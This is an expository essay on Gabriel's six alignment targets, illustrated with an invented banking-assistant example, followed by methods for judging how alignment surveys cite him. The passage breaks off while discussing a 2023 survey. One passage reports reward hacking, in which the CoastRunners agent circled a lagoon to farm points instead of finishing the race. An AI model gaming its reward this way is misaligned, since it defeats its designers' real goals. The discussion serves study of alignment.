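# How AI alignment surveys report the philosophical typology of alignment targets

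## The six alignment targets in Gabriel's 2020 paper

AI alignment is a field of research on how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want, or as the systems ought to. These aims can conflict because users sometimes want something foolish or cruel, so a system that always did the right thing would sometimes have to disappoint its user. Researchers therefore need to specify an alignment target, which is what a system's behaviour should match, such as a person's instructions, preferences or well-being.

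Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six alignment targets: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel, a political theorist at DeepMind, wrote the paper for both machine learning researchers and philosophers. He introduces each target after the first to fix a fault in the previous one, and he finds a fault in each of the six, including values. Alignment surveys have since repeated his list, shortened it, or cited the paper for other purposes.

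### The technical part and the normative part

Gabriel divides the problem of value alignment into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do. This part includes reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, to encode. Even if engineers solved the technical part completely and could give a machine any goal, they would still have to choose one.

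Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis", his name for the view that we can first learn how to align AI with something and load the values later. The agents he mainly has in mind learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. An agent that maximises total reward over time has more in common with a utilitarian, who seeks the greatest sum of happiness, than with a believer in rights, who holds that there are things one may not do to a person however much happiness they would produce. The method of building a system may thus favour some values before anyone has discussed which to choose.

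Engineers also can't avoid the normative part of alignment by having a machine learn good conduct from examples. Somebody has to choose the examples and decide whether to include the conduct of plainly unethical people. Gabriel bases this point on the distinction between facts and values. People's actions and beliefs cannot by themselves settle what they ought to do, because people can be mistaken.

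The word "value" makes the target of alignment sound more settled than it is. Gabriel quotes three similar-sounding descriptions of that target. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wanted machines to have the purpose "we really desire". The Asilomar AI Principles refer to human values. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Desires, values and intentions can require different actions, as an invented case will show.

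A man who bets every Friday types "move 5,000 to my betting account" to the AI assistant that manages his bank accounts. He means 500. The money will come out of savings he shares with his partner.

### Instructions and expressed intentions

Under the instructions target, "the agent does what I instruct it to do". The assistant moves 5,000.

Gabriel's objection is literalism, which he illustrates with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the same story in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. He complains that AI, economics, statistics and other disciplines of optimisation study how to achieve an objective but offer little on how to find the right one.

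Gabriel's modern example of the Midas problem is a boat in the computer game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along a race course, and the game does not directly reward progress round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that when researchers trained an agent to maximise the score, the boat found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the race. Gabriel sees this as a general problem. People can't easily specify a broad objective that captures everything they care about, so designers settle for a proxy, and the agent optimises the proxy.

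This is the reason for moving to expressed intentions, where "the agent does what I intend it to do". The assistant now moves 500, but to do so it must either detect that 5,000 is ten times the usual Friday sum or ask the user. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to put great effort into closing the gap between instruction and intention. In 2020 he expected this to be hard, since a machine might need a full model of human language and of the institutions that give words their implied meaning. Assistants have since become much better at interpreting requests in context. His reasons for not stopping at intentions still hold, because they apply even to a machine that interprets its user's intentions perfectly.

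One problem with intentions as an alignment target is that they are incomplete. Gabriel follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in treating an intention as part of a larger plan that the person fills in as needed. A system that works faster than its user can direct it will face choices the plan doesn't cover. Suppose a man intends to deposit 500 with a bookmaker that has just raised its minimum deposit to 600. He has formed no intention about what to do if 500 is impossible. Carrying out some intentions also requires a grasp of preferences and values, as when a user asks an assistant to do what is best for everyone.

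The more serious objection is that an intention can be irrational, based on false information, or aimed at harm. The man does intend to bet 500 of the joint savings, and an assistant that understands him better will help him do so more effectively.

Leike and colleagues deliberately left this matter aside. They proposed to train a reward model, a program that learns from a user's feedback to score an agent's behaviour, and then to train the agent against those scores. They considered only a single agent and a single user, and left out the questions of whose preferences should count, how to trade one user's off against another's, and when an agent should disobey. They also held that, given enough feedback, their method was agnostic about the ethical paradigm, which comes close to the simple thesis. This approach may well be sound engineering practice, but it means that intention alignment,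 as they framed it, answers the technical part and takes the normative part as given.

### Revealed preferences

Revealed preferences might fill the gaps that intentions leave. Under this target, "the agent does what my behaviour reveals I prefer". Gabriel acknowledges some advantages. The agent can respond in real time without waiting for orders, and it can learn to avoid outcomes that nobody wants. It can also access the data it needs, and welfare economists have long studied the approach.

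The computer science behind this target is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward function, a rule that scores what an agent does, whereas the inverse procedure tries to recover the reward function from behaviour. Russell's example is a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about how desirable coffee is. He and his collaborators also developed a cooperative version, in which only the person knows the reward function and the robot's payoff is the person's actual reward. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives Russell's three principles for beneficial machines, the third of which is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

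In the betting case, the assistant has a record of what the man has done on Fridays for years, so it would move the 500 even if he typed nothing. Intention and revealed preference support the same action this week, but they may differ next week. If he decides on Thursday to give up betting, his intention changes at once, but it will take several Fridays for the record of his conduct to reflect the change.

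In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the central difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same observed behaviour. The man may bet for the thrill, for the company of friends who bet with him, or in hope of profit. All three motives explain why he bets on Fridays, but they predict different behaviour once his friends move away.

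Gabriel cites a stronger result from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). People do not act rationally on their preferences, so an observer has to infer both a hidden reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner p, the person's way of turning wants into actions, including any biases. The observer knows only the policy π, the rule that gives the person's action in every situation, and looks for a pair that satisfies p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation.

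Three such pairs fit the man's behavior perfectly. In the first, he wants exactly what he does, so R gives 1 to each action he takes and 0 to every other, and p always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the second, he hates betting, so R has the opposite sign, but p always picks the worst action available, and he acts against his own wishes every Friday. In the third, he cares about nothing, so R is zero everywhere, but he still bets because p produces his usual behavior whatever R is. Watching him on more Fridays can't show which pair is correct.

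Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest pair, as scientists usually do with competing hypotheses, does not help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The absurd pairs are among the simplest, because a sensible account of a person's biases takes many lines to write. Any sensible pair also has a counterpart of about the same length with the reward reversed. They concluded that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about how rational the person is or what people tend to want, and that these cannot come from observation. They compare this with David Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is".

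The result applies to inference from behaviour alone, but most practical methods add assumptions. They typically treat people as optimal apart from some random noise. Real people, however, are sensitive to risk, and they discount the future more steeply over short delays than the standard models allow. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from the common models before the inferred preferences go wrong. They do not expect the ambiguity or the modelling error ever to disappear, except possibly in very narrow domains. So an assistant could learn a good deal about the man from his bank statements, but it would also need assumptions about how he makes decisions.

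Gabriel adds that, in practice, behaviour reveals preferences only about choices people have actually faced. It therefore provides little evidence about preferences in emergencies, which are rare but may be where a mistake matters most.

All this concerns how hard it is to find out what someone prefers. Gabriel also asks the deeper question of why a revealed preference should have any authority over what a machine ought to do, and he names three problems with giving it that authority.

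People sometimes prefer things that harm them. They may be unaware of the consequences, have an addiction, discount the future too steeply, or even want to hurt themselves. Addiction could explain why the man never misses a Friday.

People also have preferences about the lives of others. Some people want to restrict their neighbours' sexual or private conduct, and some preferences are malicious. An assistant that served every preference would help a man keep his partner from looking at an account.

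People's preferences also adapt, and those who expect less come to want less. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with a life of misfortune and little hope reconcile themselves more easily to deprivation. A partner who gave up years ago on having a say over the couple's savings would reveal no preference for having one.

Russell acknowledges much of this in his own essay, where he concedes that people are irrational and weak-willed, and that some are evil. He also notes that the loser of a chess game did not lose on purpose. According to Quanta Magazine, his gut feeling is that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. They may be able to, but they would need a standard for judging which preferences are harmful, and the behaviour that expresses a preference doesn't provide one. This was Gabriel's objection, that preferences need a further evaluative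 standard.

### Informed preferences

Gabriel's fourth target, "informed preferences or desires", corrects the person's preferences. The agent is to do "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed". Gabriel calls this target "ideal preferences" in the abstract. The agent no longer inherits mistakes that come from poor reasoning or missing facts, and it may come nearer to what the person authentically wants.

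Whether the assistant transfers the money now depends on why the man bets. Suppose he believes he is ahead over the years, but his bank statements show he is 20,000 behind. If he would stop betting on learning this, the assistant doesn't transfer the money, even though he intends the bet and has revealed a preference for it. If he already knows the exact figure and regards it as the price of his Friday evenings, the information wouldn't change his choice, so the assistant transfers the 500.

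Gabriel objects that the approach is no longer strictly empiricist. Nobody can observe what a person would prefer if perfectly informed, so the designer has to apply a corrective filter to the person's actual preferences. Some technical work attempts this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sorts methods by Gabriel's targets. It places inverse reinforcement learning under revealed preferences and suggests that methods which try to remove cognitive biases aim at informed preferences. The filter is where Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions have to enter, because calling something a bias means judging how the person should have reasoned.

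Even a filter that removed every misinformed or irrational preference would let harmful ones through. Hume held that reason concerns means, so someone with full information and flawless reasoning could still have any end, including harming themselves or others. A well-informed gambler, for example, may be content to gamble with his partner's money.

Philosophers in another tradition, among them Immanuel Kant, Derek Parfit and Sen, hold that rationality also requires people to choose worthwhile ends. On their view, someone who gives up health and friendship to count the blades of grass in a field is irrational, however efficiently he counts. If they are right, informed preferences might exclude the harmful ones after all. Gabriel looks for a less controversial target because, he observes, many people reject this conception of reason and those who accept it disagree about which ends it requires.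 He gave the same reason for moving on in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), where he said that appealing to ideal preferences raises the question of what rationality really means, and that the answers may not be the ones hoped for.

### Interests

Under the fifth target, "interest or well-being", the agent should do "what is in my interest, or what is best for me, objectively speaking". This depends on what makes a person's life go well, regardless of what the person wants. Gabriel calls this approach quasi-empiricist. Researchers can't detect a person's interest directly, but they can gather evidence about what people think contributes to well-being and about what in fact helps a human life. He mentions health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth.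 He draws on the economics of human development, and on Sen's and Martha Nussbaum's idea that welfare consists of being able to exercise certain core capabilities.

People also disagree about well-being, but Gabriel thinks this disagreement is relatively narrow. The target addresses two of the worst earlier objections: an assistant that served a person's real interests would not help them harm themselves, and one that respected the interests of everyone in a group would be less likely to harm others.

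In the betting case, an assistant aligned with informed preferences gives the man his 500 if he knows his losses and still wants to bet. An assistant aligned with his interests weighs his financial security and his relationship against the pleasure of the evening, and probably leaves the savings alone. The outcome is uncertain because autonomy is also on the list of goods, and Gabriel gives no rule for weighing one good against another.

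Gabriel finds human interests inadequate as a complete goal for AI, but he keeps them as a limit on what AI may do in pursuit of any goal. He proposes that AI should not act in ways detrimental to human interests, and he calls this a "second rough boundary condition" for acceptable development and use, alongside safety requirements. A bare list of the six targets would not show this second role.

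Interests are inadequate as an alignment target because something can be in a person's interest without that person being entitled to it. Stealing may be in someone's interest. Punishing an innocent scapegoat to avert violence might be in a society's collective interest, but it would still be wrong. The savings account example has the same problem. Suppose the man did want the 5,000, to clear a private debt at a ruinous rate. Paying the debt would be objectively good for him, but half the money would still belong to his partner, who had not agreed. An assistant that serves only his interests would consider his partner only to the extent that the relationship is good for him.

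One can add the partner's interests to the calculation, but then somebody must decide whose interests count and how to trade one person's against another's. Gabriel asks about people not yet born and about animals. He also suspects that some things matter apart from anybody's interests, such as the intrinsic value of the environment. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he called well-being a good proximate goal, and remarked that by this stage one seems to have arrived indirectly at a kind of utilitarian AI.

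### Values

The last target is values, and an agent aligned with them does "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society". Values here are, roughly, facts about what is good or bad and about what sorts of things people ought to promote. This meaning is much narrower than the one in the phrase "value alignment", where "value" can stand for any of the six targets.

Philosophers dispute whether moral facts exist. Gabriel thinks this dispute matters less for alignment than one might fear, because in practice designers can only align a machine with somebody's beliefs about value. It is better if moral facts exist and people's beliefs track them, but even if not, shared moral beliefs still help communities to cooperate and restrain malice.

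Gabriel sees three further advantages in using moral principles as the target. They can combine the other targets in one scheme, as in John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. When several people are involved, principles can include justice and rights, which a sum of well-being would leave out. They can also cover animals, the natural world and future people, which a target based on one person's will or welfare may miss.

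If the assistant follows Mill, it will let the man bet his own money, however unwisely, but will not touch the shared savings unless his partner agrees. So it offers to send 500 from his current account. This approach is more tolerant of unwise bets than the interests target, but stricter about his partner's share of the savings.

That answer came from Mill, however, while the definition refers to what "the individual or society" holds to be right. The man may believe that whoever earns more decides how to spend the savings. His society may condemn gambling altogether, or it may let either holder of a joint account do as he pleases. The transfer would be different under each of these views.

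Gabriel himself states both difficulties. The first is specifying the principles. AI might serve everyone's combined interests with priority for the worst-off, embody human virtues such as compassion and wisdom, or follow an ethic of mutual recognition and collective bonds, as in the southern African tradition of ubuntu. The second is determining who has the right to choose among these principles: one person, a particular society, or humanity at large, if humanity has common moral beliefs.

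Later papers have questioned Gabriel's definition of values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which endorses the turn from preferences to an explicitly moral target, notes that Gabriel means only those values that bear on how an AI system should behave, whereas it uses the term for evaluative concepts and judgements generally. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds the definition vague and hard to put into practice. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it instead defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Researchers can ask users about these criteria. The criticism is fair if one wants a specification to build from, but Gabriel's definition leaves its content to be supplied by some moral view, and he devotes the rest of his paper to how people might supply it.

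### Principles that combine the targets

Gabriel argues that designers should not align AI with instructions, expressed intentions or revealed preferences alone, and that properly aligned AI must also guard against unethical and imprudent conduct. One way to do this is to build in objective constraints on what an agent may do. He thinks it would be more useful to find principles that "situate human direction within a moral framework" which people widely endorse despite their different beliefs. The user's direction still counts, within limits, so Gabriel does not treat the five targets other than values as failures.

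A sensible assistant in the betting case would draw on most of the list, because no single target covers everything it should consider. It would learn from the instruction that the man wants a transfer, and from his past behaviour that the extra zero is a mistake. It would send 500 because that is the sum he intended. His interests might justify a warning or a monthly ceiling. The assistant would also consider what he is entitled to spend, and so would not touch the joint savings until his partner had agreed.

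Gabriel says that his discussion of the six targets focuses "primarily on one-person-one-agent scenarios", which is why most of the definitions use "I" and "my". Other people appear as victims of malicious preferences or as holders of rival interests, but the list is not meant to settle whose instructions or interests a system should serve. Presenting the six as a complete account of alignment with humanity ignores this restriction.

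Short versions also leave out other things. Gabriel's own summary for DeepMind's website, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), omits informed preferences and goes straight from the faults of revealed preferences to "underlying human interests and values". A later restatement, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), names all six targets.

Gabriel devotes the last and longest part of the paper to how the principles should be chosen. He sees the task as finding a fair way to choose them when people disagree about morality, rather than finding the true moral theory for engineers to install. Even if someone found that theory, he argues, people would still reasonably disagree, as the philosopher John Rawls held, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on those who reject it.

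Gabriel explores three ways to choose principles for AI. First, designers could look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people of different creeds accept for different reasons. Human rights are his leading candidate, though the most widely supported rights are mostly prohibitions, which give little guidance on what goals to pursue. Second, designers could follow Rawls and ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects that they would want safe AI, probably some human control over it, and perhaps a rule that it benefit the worst-off most. Third, people could combine their views by social choice. He is wary of adding up preferences, since theorems in the tradition of Kenneth Arrow show that every rule for combining them violates some mild condition of reasonableness. He has more hope for voting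 and public deliberation, which can both settle what the principles are and give them legitimacy.

Gabriel allows that these procedures may work best in combination. He wants the resulting process to cope with the possibility of widespread moral error, because past societies accepted serious injustices without noticing them and ours may be doing the same. He warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

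## How to judge a summary and a citation

A survey of a whole research field can give Gabriel only a paragraph, or more often a sentence, so it has to leave out most of his argument. It may list the six alignment targets accurately but never mention them again. Another survey may get a detail wrong but build its own argument on one of his distinctions. The faithfulness of the summary therefore has to be judged separately from how the survey uses the citation.

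### Tests of faithfulness

A reader can most easily check how many of the six targets a survey names. Informed preferences and interests deserve particular attention because they are the two targets that correct a person's choices for that person's own sake. A survey that omits both covers only what people ask for or choose and what is morally right. It has no obvious place for a gambler who harms nobody else but wrongly believes he is ahead.

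The number of targets shows little about how they relate to each other. Gabriel offers them as alternative answers to a single question, so a faithful summary keeps them on one level. If a survey treats interests as a kind of preference, its readers will conclude that what is good for people is one of the things they want, whereas he argues that the two can differ. Values are a partial exception because he thinks moral principles can combine the other targets. A survey that places values above the rest therefore has some support in his text, provided it gives that reason.

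Definitions matter because the names are ordinary words, and someone who sees "interests" in a bare list may think of hobbies. Objections matter too, because they explain why the list has more than one item. A survey needn't repeat them all, but if it mentions that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, readers can see why anyone would look beyond revealed preferences.

Gabriel concludes in favor of principles that combine human direction with moral limits, and a fair way of choosing them. A survey that reports that he picks values as the target and rejects the other five gets this conclusion wrong, even if it names and defines all six correctly.

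Adding these tests up into a score would be a mistake, because a survey that passes the first four but reports the opposite conclusion is worse than one that only mentions the conclusion. The tests also don't apply to every survey that cites the paper. A survey of training techniques might cite Gabriel for the point that designers have to choose which values to encode. The citation would be correct even if the survey named none of the six targets, because Gabriel does say this. Such a survey only has to be accurate about what it reports.

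### Errors of quotation

Researchers who study citations call it a quotation error when a cited work does not support the statement that cites it. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable scale for such errors. Three annotators compared 1,444 citations in library and information science articles with the works cited. They first reduced each citing statement to the part that the citation should support, leaving out the citing author's own additions. They then gave the citation the most serious of six grades that applied. Invented claims about Gabriel's paper show how the scale works.

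| Grade | Meaning | Invented claim about the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | The cited work is on another topic | It shows that larger models need more training data |
| Peripheral | The topic is related, but the claim does not appear | It finds that paid raters are the cheapest source of data on preferences |
| Misreported | The claim appears, but with wrong details | It distinguishes four alignment targets |
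| Contradicted | The cited work holds the opposite | It argues that machines can learn what is right from behaviour alone |
| Partially supported | The claim has a basis but goes too far | It rejects preferences as a guide for AI |
| Accurate | The claim matches in scope and strength | It distinguishes instructions, intentions and values, among other targets |

He and colleagues count the first four grades as major errors and partial support as a minor one. A verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" has no room for partial support. *SemanticCite* (2025), which proposes software that checks citations against full texts, identifies this weakness in earlier methods. Partial support may be the grade that matters most for summaries of philosophy, because shortening an argument tends to remove its qualifications. For example, Gabriel rejects preferences as the only guide for AI, but a summary can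 easily drop the word "only".

On this scale, a survey may omit targets as long as it doesn't imply that its list is complete. If it names three targets, it can say that they are among those Gabriel discusses, but saying that he distinguishes three would misreport him.

Medicine has the best figures on how common quotation errors are. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations. They estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations were wrong and that 8.0 percent had major errors, usually meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. In one minor error, a paper reported "42 patients" where its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. They found no improvement since the 1980s. Results varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find any error rate from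 5 to 46 percent.

Some of the apparent differences in reported error rates come from what researchers count. A paper may cite the same work several times, so dividing errors by the number of works cited gives a higher rate than dividing by the number of citations. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, found about 24 errors per hundred references in 15 studies, but an error rate of 14.5 percent when he counted each quotation separately. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, reported a rate of 25.4 percent across 28 studies, which they later lowered to 17.0 percent by correcting for repeated citations. An alignment survey can also cite Gabriel in its introduction, in a chapter on ethics and in a footnote, and the three citations may differ in accuracy.

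Outside medicine the evidence is thinner. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations in high-impact journals and found errors in 25 percent. None of these figures can be used as the expected error rate for alignment surveys. The medical studies rarely looked at review articles, and Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of how people quote a single paper, since a researcher may choose a paper because others misquote it. An examination of how surveys report Gabriel has the same weakness, so its findings are evidence about how one paper is reported, not about how careful alignment researchers are in general.

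### The test of use

A reader can test whether a survey uses a cited work by deleting the citation and everything the survey credits to that work, then checking whether the survey's definitions, organisation or conclusions would change. Deleting only the name and date would leave almost any text intact. If a survey defines alignment as doing what the user intends and cites Gabriel in a list with others, removing him changes nothing. But a survey that has separate chapters on preferences, interests and values because he separated them would lose its organisation.

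Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan proposed the distinction behind this test in 1975. They classified the citations in thirty articles on theoretical high-energy physics from the *Physical Review*, using four pairs of categories. A citation was conceptual if it took an idea from the cited work and operational if it took a tool or method. It was organic if the citing paper needed the cited work and perfunctory if it merely acknowledged that the work existed. They judged 41 percent of the citations perfunctory. The other two pairs recorded whether the citing paper built on the cited work or offered an alternative to it, and whether it treated that work as correct or disputed it.

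Organic and perfunctory citations are close to what we would now call substantive and ceremonial ones. The pairs are independent, so an author who attacks a paper at length still cites it organically. Moravcsik and Murugesan also had a category for redundant citations, where several works are cited for the same point and any one of them would be enough.

The share of perfunctory citations is not always 41 percent. Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra replaced the paired headings with six mutually exclusive classes and found only 20 percent of citations perfunctory, again in high-energy physics, though their sample included letters as well as full articles. Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978), in *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, tested whether their own classification was reproducible and then extended it to other specialties of theoretical physics.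 In a 1983 study of business administration, citing authors considered fewer than a third of the works they had cited essential.

Other schemes have many more categories. In 1965 Ben-Ami Lipetz proposed 29 labels for the relation between a citing and a cited paper, among them "noted only", "applied" and "refuted". He wanted to help users of citation indexes avoid the many papers that would be of no use to them, but the labelling took so much work that commercial indexes did not adopt it. A Scottish project of 1981 had 26 labels, starting with "paying homage". That much detail is useful in an index, but the distinction between organic and perfunctory citations is enough for judging what a survey does with a typology, and two readers are more likely to agree on it.

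The more recent *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes software for checking manuscripts, treats whether a source supports a claim and why the citation is there as separate checks. Baethge and Jergas report a study by Baethge which suggests that, at least in psychiatry, most errors occur in citations that matter to the citing paper's message rather than in ceremonial ones, where they would do little harm. Of the wrong quotations in the study, 21 percent were of high importance to that message, 74 percent were of intermediate importance, and only 5 percent were negligible.

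The deletion test shows what a citation does in the text but not why the author put it there. Surveys of researchers give some idea of the reasons. In *GhostCite* (2026), which had small samples, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI admitted to citing AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 23 of 30 reviewers did not check references thoroughly. A ceremonial citation of Gabriel doesn't prove that the author hasn't read him, since people who know a paper well also cite it in passing.

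The test can also miss an idea that a survey takes from Gabriel without citing him at that point, because deleting the survey's citations leaves the idea in place. Readers can detect this only by comparing the two texts, and even then both may have drawn on an older source.

### Trying the tests on four other texts

Most studies of quotation accuracy rely on outsiders to judge small samples, as Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) point out in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* They instead asked 2,648 authors each to assess a real citation of their own work and say what purpose it seemed to serve. Nobody has asked Gabriel to assess how a set of alignment surveys cite him, but he has condensed his typology in two later texts with co-authors, and these give some idea of how much he thinks can be left out.

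Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) give the shorter list in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. They write that AI researchers have "three prominent answers" to the question of what to align AI with: instructions, intentions and preferences. They object that all three can be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and argue for values instead. Leaving informed preferences and interests off the list is not an error, because the sentence describes what researchers were proposing, not every possible target.

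The missing ideas also appear elsewhere in the chapter, where a reader who only counted names would miss them. Gabriel and Ghazavi include well-being among their examples of value. They also discuss bringing many people's views together through Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

They make substantive use of Gabriel's 2020 paper but hardly use its typology. They cite it for the problem of choosing principles when people disagree about morality, and for the hope of a global overlapping consensus. Without these two ideas, their closing argument for "social value alignment", meaning alignment with principles that the people affected widely endorse, would lose much of its content. So a reader has to check separately whether a text uses Gabriel's paper and whether it uses his six targets.

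In the value alignment chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling give the full list in one sentence, as goals that people have suggested, and don't define any of them there. Their reasons for looking beyond revealed preferences are mostly the same as in the 2020 paper, but they cite other works at that point. This is a small example of reliance on a paper that deleting its citations would not reveal.

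After listing the six targets, the chapter treats alignment as a relation between four parties (the assistant, the user, the developer and society) and describes ways an assistant can favour one at the expense of another. This account does not use the targets and would stand without the sentence that lists them. An earlier citation of the same paper matters more to the chapter, because it introduces the division between technical and normative questions, and the chapter then takes up the normative one. Gabriel and Keeling also say that they want to get beyond cases of one person and one agent, to which Gabriel had restricted the original list. They therefore had a reason to leave the typology behind, and a complete list in one sentence was enough for their purposes.

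The clearest example of a paper that gives a complete list of targets without using it is Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). The paper divides alignment into direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, and social alignment, with the goals of everyone the system affects. A footnote to a sentence on the difficulties of direct alignment lists all six targets, "among other options", and refers readers to Gabriel for more. Removing the footnote would not change either definition or the paper's three steps of identifying a goal, conveying it and turning it into action.

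Korinek and Balwit's footnote names all six alignment targets correctly but misses Gabriel's reason for listing them. It introduces them as alternative definitions of alignment "with similar flavor", while Gabriel lists them because he thinks their differences are significant and hidden by the similar wording. The footnote passes the count of names, so only the tests about definitions and objections show what is missing.

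His objections would also have been relevant to Korinek and Balwit's argument, which starts from a simple model in which one can translate back and forth between an agent's goals and its actions. Work on inverse reinforcement learning casts doubt on this translation, because many different goals fit the same behaviour. Korinek and Balwit do warn that human goals are hard to determine because they conflict and shift, but they draw this warning from psychology. In an economics paper about conflicts between operators and society, a footnote can reasonably just point to a fuller discussion.

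Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman show the opposite pattern in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*. They take up only Gabriel's definition of values, not the typology. They call the definition "hard to operationalize" and use it to show that existing work lacks a workable one before they turn to Charles Taylor's. Without this passage, their case for needing a new definition would be weaker, although the new definition itself would survive. Under the 1975 classification, the citation is organic and negational.

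Klingefjord and colleagues' summary of Gabriel is also slightly inaccurate. They credit him with separating "stated and revealed preferences" from values, but his six targets include expressed intentions rather than stated preferences. An intention is a plan to do something, whereas one can prefer an outcome without planning anything. They also quote his general description of values but omit his next step, which is that in practice designers can only align AI with people's beliefs about value. That step answers part of their complaint, since designers can ask people what they believe, but he gives no method for turning those beliefs into training data.

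Elsewhere, the same paper cites Gabriel and a survey of alignment only to support the claim that aligning AI with human values is important. Either reference would support that claim just as well alone, so the citations are redundant. A single verdict on how the paper uses Gabriel would hide the difference between this use and the one in the passage on definitions.

### Disagreement and changing versions

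Two careful people can apply these tests and come to different answers. Researchers usually measure such disagreement with a statistic called kappa, which compares the agreement they observe with what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means the coders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. He and colleagues report 0.748 for their six grades and 0.752 after merging them into three, which is roughly three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance. Reaching this agreement took three specialists and several rounds of practice, with new guidelines after each round. In medicine, only seven of the 46 studies that Baethge and Jergas combined reported a value, and the average was 0.73.

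Readers may well agree less often on whether a survey uses the philosophical typology than on whether it names a target such as interests. They can check the text for the name, but to judge use they have to guess whether the survey's chapters would look different without Gabriel. The best protection is to quote the survey with each verdict, so that a reader who disagrees can say where.

A survey's wording can change, because many alignment surveys first appear as preprints, which their authors can revise at any time. For example, İlter (2026) checked 5,514 references in 50 surveys of language models and generative AI, and reported in the preprint *The 17% Gap* that 17 percent could not be matched to any existing work. By his own breakdown, 78.5 percent of those failures came from software that garbled the text of real references. The preprint is now titled *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*,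 so an accurate quotation from the first version would now look like a misquotation. A judgement of a survey applies only to the version examined, and needs to include that version's number or date.

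## The Peking University survey: the targets reported as kinds of intention

In October 2023 Jiaming Ji and many co-authors, most of them at Peking University, posted *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*. They announced it on the forum LessWrong as a starting point for AI researchers new to the subject, and asked readers to report anything "unclear or misstated". The quotations here come from a later revision that cites papers published in 2024.

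The survey sorts alignment research by method. Ji and his co-authors use "forward alignment" to mean training a system, both by feedback and in ways that keep it aligned in situations unlike those in its training. Backward alignment means checking the trained system and governing its use. The checks lead to new requirements for the next round of training, so the two form a cycle. The survey introduces Gabriel's work before the chapters on methods, in section 1.2.2, which discusses what alignment aims at.

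### Intentions as the general category

Ji and his co-authors begin by saying that no definition of alignment is universally accepted. They quote the question about user intentions from Leike and colleagues, and a similar one from OpenAI about making systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Because both questions focus on human intentions, they conclude that a clear definition of alignment needs an accurate account of those intentions. They note that "human" might mean one person or all of humanity. They then write that Gabriel "breaks down intentions into several categories" and name three, followed by "and so on": instruction ("follow my direct orders"), expressed intentions ("act on my underlying wishes") and revealed preferences ("reflect my behavior-based preferences").

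Gabriel distinguishes six possible goals of alignment, and intentions are one of them. His abstract lists them between instructions and revealed preferences, and says there are "significant differences" between AI systems aligned with each goal. Ji and his co-authors use intentions, the second item on Gabriel's list, as the heading for all the others. The resulting list is odd even on its own, because "expressed intentions" becomes one kind of intention alongside instructions, which are surely expressed too.

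A preference is not a kind of intention. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of intent for people who create things with AI systems, explains the difference using the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions, which Gabriel also uses. Desires can only influence what a person does, and the person weighs them against each other. An intention settles what the person will do, resists reconsideration and limits what else they can plan. The man with the joint savings account can spend all week wanting both to bet and to save. Once he has decided to bet 500 on Friday, he can't also plan to spend the same 500 on a new boiler. He may also prefer that one horse win without intending anything about the race, since he can't control the result.

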